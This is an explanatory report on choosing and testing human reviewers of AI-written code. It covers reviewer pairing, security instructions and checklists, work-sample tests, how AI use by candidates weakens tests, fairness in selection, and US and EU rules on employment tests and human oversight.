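Two average reviewers would together catch 64% of flaws if their misses were independent (1 − .60 × .60), but they would catch fewer because some flaws are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. One reviewer still catches 40% overall. Two together catch 91% of the easy flaws and 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall.

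The table applies these figures to 1,000 changes, of which 50 are flawed.

| Arrangement | Share of flaws caught | Flaws caught (of 50) | Extra reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average reviewer | 40% | 20 | none |
| One high scorer, validity .20 | 44% | 22 | none |
| One high scorer, validity .30 | 46% | 23 | none |
| Two average reviewers, half the flaws hard | 55% | 27 or 28 | 167 hours |
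| Two average reviewers, independent misses | 64% | 32 | 167 hours |

Each additional flaw caught therefore takes the second reviewer 14 to 22 hours. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound changes, the two together flag 19%, and about 86 more sound changes go back to their authors. A second review is wasted on a corrected typo in a help page, but it may well be worth the time for code that charges customers or controls who can see their data. If such code makes up a tenth of all changes, a second review of that code alone takes 17 hours.

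It also matters who the second reviewer is. A specialist who catches 40% of the easy flaws and 40% of the hard ones would have the same overall catch rate as everyone else. But the specialist and an ordinary reviewer would together catch 64% of the flaws, compared with 55% for two ordinary reviewers. For the double discount, the specialist might be whoever maintains the pricing system, and an aptitude test can't identify that person.

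Two reviewers may also each leave the careful reading to the other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tried their proposed template for planning human oversight on a hiring system with two designated overseers, and found a risk that neither would feel fully responsible. The calculations above assume that both people read as carefully as they would alone. An employer can make careful reading by both more likely by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has finished.

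### Telling reviewers what to look for

One experiment produced a far larger gain than any of these without changing the reviewers. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It could write users' private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break.

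The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the other three to look for security problems, and gave two of these a checklist as well, one with 22 questions and the other with only the seven relevant to this code.

| Group | People | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
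| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12% for people without special instructions and 54% for people in the other three groups. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is in the odds of detection; the detection rate was about four and a half times as high. The gain of 42 percentage points is about seven times what the employer could expect from selecting the top quarter of scorers on a test with a validity of .30.

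The checklists did not significantly improve on the bare instruction, even though the short one had items pointing toward both flaws. Years of professional experience had no clear effect either.

Some people who had only the instruction still missed the weak password protection. The most common explanation was that they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognize it. A job-knowledge test might identify reviewers who have that knowledge, but a short lesson might make the test unnecessary.

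The experiment probably overstates what an employer would gain. The code had no other planted flaws, so we can't tell whether people looking for security problems overlook an ordinary bug like the double discount. The one-sentence instruction may also lose its effect once reviewers have seen it above every pull request for a year. Even so, adding it takes almost no effort, so an employer should try it before reorganizing who reviews what.

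Checklists might help more with ordinary defects, because they reduce how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. Researchers tested this by having 67 professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India review the same three changes to a text editor's code that Baum and colleagues used in their working memory experiment. Some reviewed the code however they liked, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had a guided version that led them through the code one class and method at a time.

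Across all three changes, neither checklist clearly improved defect detection. On the hardest change, developers with the ordinary checklist reported less mental load and found defects somewhat faster. The guided checklist seemed to help with the smallest change, but that result disappeared when the researchers accounted for stress, working hours and review time. The guided checklist also added about half an hour to the session.

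The developers found only about 6% of the defects, whereas those in the original experiment had found 38%. Most of these developers seldom reviewed code, more than half had already worked over eight hours that day, and many could not answer basic questions about what the changes did. The original group was also partly self-selected, since many people had dropped out. A checklist is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the code, so an employer needs to find out whether its reviewers do before relying on their approvals.

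### A test made of code reviews

A work-sample test is the most direct way to find out which programmers catch flaws. All ten programmers would review the same 20 code changes, ten flawed and ten sound, with the flawed ones taken from past incidents if possible. The employer should leave out any change that a candidate wrote or is likely to remember. At ten minutes a change, the test takes each person 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about 33 hours for all ten, plus preparation time.

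By the earlier rough estimate, a detection score based on ten flawed changes would have a reliability of about .53, so it should correlate about .73 (the square root of .53) with a person's true skill at this kind of test. It will predict everyday reviewing less well, because people try harder when they know somebody is scoring them. If skill in the test correlates .6 with skill at work, which is another guess, the score's validity would be about .44 (.73 × .6). That is close to the X-ray test's validity of .41 over 17 months of airport screening.

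With a correlation of .44, the two programmers out of ten who did best on the work sample would catch about 48% of flawed changes, a gain of 8 points. The same allowance for everyday work would cut the gain from an aptitude test to 2 or 3 points. On these assumptions, the extra time for the work sample would soon be recovered compared with using second reviewers, who take 167 hours for every 1,000 changes.

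A work sample can also show that nobody is good enough, which an aptitude score can't. If the best programmer finds only two of the ten flaws, the employer needs smaller code changes, better tests or more training.

Some misses may be too serious for a high overall score to make up for. Peh and colleagues cite results from one medical school where many students with high overall marks had skipped steps essential to patient safety. Some licensing exams fail a candidate for certain critical errors regardless of their other marks. An employer could likewise fail anyone who approves code that exposes customer records. But whether a person catches one particular flaw is mostly luck, so the test would need several flaws of that kind for the rule to be fair.

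### When candidates may use AI

If the test allows AI, as a realistic one would, a candidate can paste each change into an AI system and hand in its verdict. Peh and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, addresses this problem. They call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as pasting, the AI floor, *c*. They assume that people who can do the human part of a task pass it, and that everyone else falls back on the AI's answer. If *F* is the probability that a person can do the human part, the person's chance of passing is:

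*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*

In test theory, an item's information is a measure of how precisely it locates a person's ability. Information adds up across items, so a test made of weak items has to be longer. Peh and colleagues prove that the floor multiplies an item's information by:

1 − *c* / *P*

This is the share of the pass rate beyond what copying alone would achieve. The item keeps all its information if copying never works (*c* = 0) and none if copying always works (*c* = *P* = 1).

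The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested rejected 55% of the wrong changes at their best setting, so this example uses .55 for *c*. For a candidate with an even chance of finding the flaw unaided, *P* is .55 + .45 × .5, or .775, and the item keeps 1 − .55/.775, or 29%, of its information. The employer would need 34 flawed changes to learn as much as it would from ten without AI. For a candidate with a 20% chance of finding the flaw unaided, the item keeps only 14%.

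The test becomes impractically long when the AI is nearly perfect. In Farrag's experiment, AI models caught about 99% of the flawed short programs. With a floor of 99%, an item of medium difficulty keeps half a percent of its information, so the test would need 199 times as many items.

An employer should therefore try each flawed change on an AI system first and mostly use those whose flaws it misses. A few attempts are not enough, because an AI that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. It takes 29 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The employer must also try other shortcuts a candidate might use, such as pasting the code in pieces, and repeat the whole check whenever the AI model changes. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model could overcome many of the usual ways of making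 a task hard.

Peh and colleagues' design has two other features that would suit a review test. After candidates submit their work, they lose access to the AI and answer short questions about what they submitted. In a review test, a reviewer might have to name an input that triggers the reported bug. Peh and colleagues also record time but do not score it, because the fastest candidate is always the one who submits the AI's answer without reading it.

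These tests also give candidates every fact they need, so that knowledge of the job doesn't affect the score. That suits code review less well, because knowledge of the project may be the main thing people add to an AI reviewer. An employer choosing among its own programmers should therefore test them on its own code and let that knowledge count. There is also little evidence yet about how well such tests work. Peh and colleagues found no published validation of the commercial coding tests that allow AI.

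### When AI can sit the aptitude test

The same formula applies when candidates take an aptitude test at home. If an AI system answers 95% of the questions correctly and everyone who gets stuck uses it, a question of medium difficulty gives less than 3% as much information about a candidate's ability as it would without AI.

In *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) gave two AI models tests that employers use. GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile on verbal reasoning, while the older GPT-3.5 scored around the 60th. Both did very badly at number series. Those models are long out of date, and an employer should assume that current ones can answer both verbal and number-series questions.

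Testing can lose most of its benefit even if only a minority of candidates cheat. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates use AI to get near-perfect scores, and that they are average reviewers. An employer who takes the top 25 gets all 20 of them and only five honest candidates. At a validity of .30, the average gain in catch rate falls from 5.7 points to less than 2. The employer has also selected people who hand in an AI system's answers as their own, which is alarming when their job is to check AI output.

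The employer can supervise the test so that new candidates don't have an AI system do it for them. The ten programmers' old scores are still usable if someone supervised their test, or if they took it before AI systems could do it.

### Fairness

Black and white candidates differ moderately in their average scores on aptitude tests. When an employer takes only the highest scorers, even a moderate difference between groups' averages produces a large difference in who gets chosen.

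Suppose two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, and the employer selects everyone above a cutoff that a quarter of the higher-scoring group passes. Only 12% of the other group would pass. The adverse impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, would be .48, below the usual U.S. benchmark of .80.

If the test predicts the catch rate with a validity of .30, and the groups differ in catch rate only as much as their scores predict, that difference is .15 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points. An employer who could select directly on the ability to catch flaws, with a cutoff that a quarter of the first group reaches, would find that about 20% of the second group qualifies, and the ratio of the two rates would be .82. Most of the disparity from selecting on test scores therefore comes from using a weak predictor, which is a good reason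 to measure review skill more directly. A work sample could also produce group differences, though, so an employer would have to check for them.

*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) compared combinations of six selection methods, including aptitude tests, structured interviews and integrity tests, using the lower validity estimates from Sackett and colleagues. Leaving out the aptitude test generally reduced validity little or not at all, and it substantially reduced adverse impact. Psychologists had long believed that employers could not give up these tests without choosing noticeably worse workers. Reaching an adverse impact ratio of .80 still required giving up some validity, but less than researchers had thought.

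Critics who believe the old validity estimates would expect a larger loss. The study also concerns overall job performance, not code review. But there is less evidence that aptitude predicts review skill than that it predicts job performance, so the case for accepting the disparity is no stronger for code review.

### US rules on employment tests

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more often than another. An employer whose test has this effect has traditionally had to show that the test is related to the job. The decades-old Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures explain how to do so.

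The federal government is now trying to undo much of this. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the opinion treats aptitude tests as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and would require employers to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

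Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns that employers can still face liability for disparate impact, because the executive branch's opinion lacks the force of law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, also wants to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed the withdrawal as a plan in July, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

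Federal agencies must still use job-related tests. OPM, the government's personnel agency, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employers base their tests on a sound analysis of the job. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair on the other side of the dispute, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that under this law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

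An employer can judge much more easily whether someone will catch flaws in AI-written code from a work sample of code review than from a number-series test. An employer that prefers the number-series test should keep records of how well the scores predict which of its reviewers catch flaws, although records from ten people will prove very little.

### What EU law and oversight frameworks ask of overseers

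The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need.

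These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

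A coding agent that edits an invoice function is not high-risk just because it writes code, so most code review falls outside these articles. But National Law Review lists AI used in employment among the high-risk areas. If the employer used an AI system to score its programmers' work samples and assigned jobs based on the scores, that system might need competent human overseers.

Article 26 does not define competence or prescribe a test for it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, overseers need the relevant skills, permission and willingness to intervene, an accurate understanding of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and information that reveals the problem in time. An aptitude test can help assess only some of these requirements. Even a brilliant reviewer may not prevent much harm if they can't block a merge or if their bonus depends on how many changes get through. Gaube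 and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For code review, that means counting the flaws that reach customers, whatever the reviewers' qualifications. They also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control. A list of reviewers with excellent test scores could easily create that illusion if nobody measured how many flaws the reviewers miss.

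In both frameworks, competence is something an organization has to maintain. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to train overseers to recognize their own fatigue and to preserve their skill in the underlying work. Their position paper draws mostly on research about other kinds of automation, so it can't show how much these measures would help code reviewers. But the advice is hard to reconcile with picking the two best scorers once and having them do nothing but review.

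### When each kind of test is reasonable

Aptitude tests make the most sense when an employer is choosing people who can't yet do the work. For example, a company might plan to hire 50 trainees from 1,000 applicants and teach them to review AI-written code. A work sample would mostly show who already knows how to program. A supervised aptitude test can compare everyone in about an hour, stays usable when the AI systems change, and helps predict who will learn quickly. Because the company would hire only the top 5%, even a validity of .20 would raise the catch rate by about 6 points, if the test still predicts that well after training. The company would have to weigh that gain against the effect on group selection rates, which is also greatest when an employer takes only the top scorers.

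Direct testing makes more sense for people who already program, like the ten programmers. It measures their knowledge of the system and shows whether anyone is good enough. Its main drawback is that the employer has to keep finding new flawed changes as AI systems change and programmers discuss the old ones. A small firm with few past incidents may have to plant flaws itself, and these will probably be easier to find than the ones its agents produce.

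An employer can also use both tests, but the aptitude test adds little to the work sample. If the work sample has a validity of .44, the aptitude test .25, and the two correlate .30, the best combination reaches about .46. That gain is too small to justify a new round of aptitude testing. If the employer already has aptitude scores it trusts, it could use them to choose between two programmers who did about equally well on the work sample, since a difference of one flaw in ten is mostly luck.
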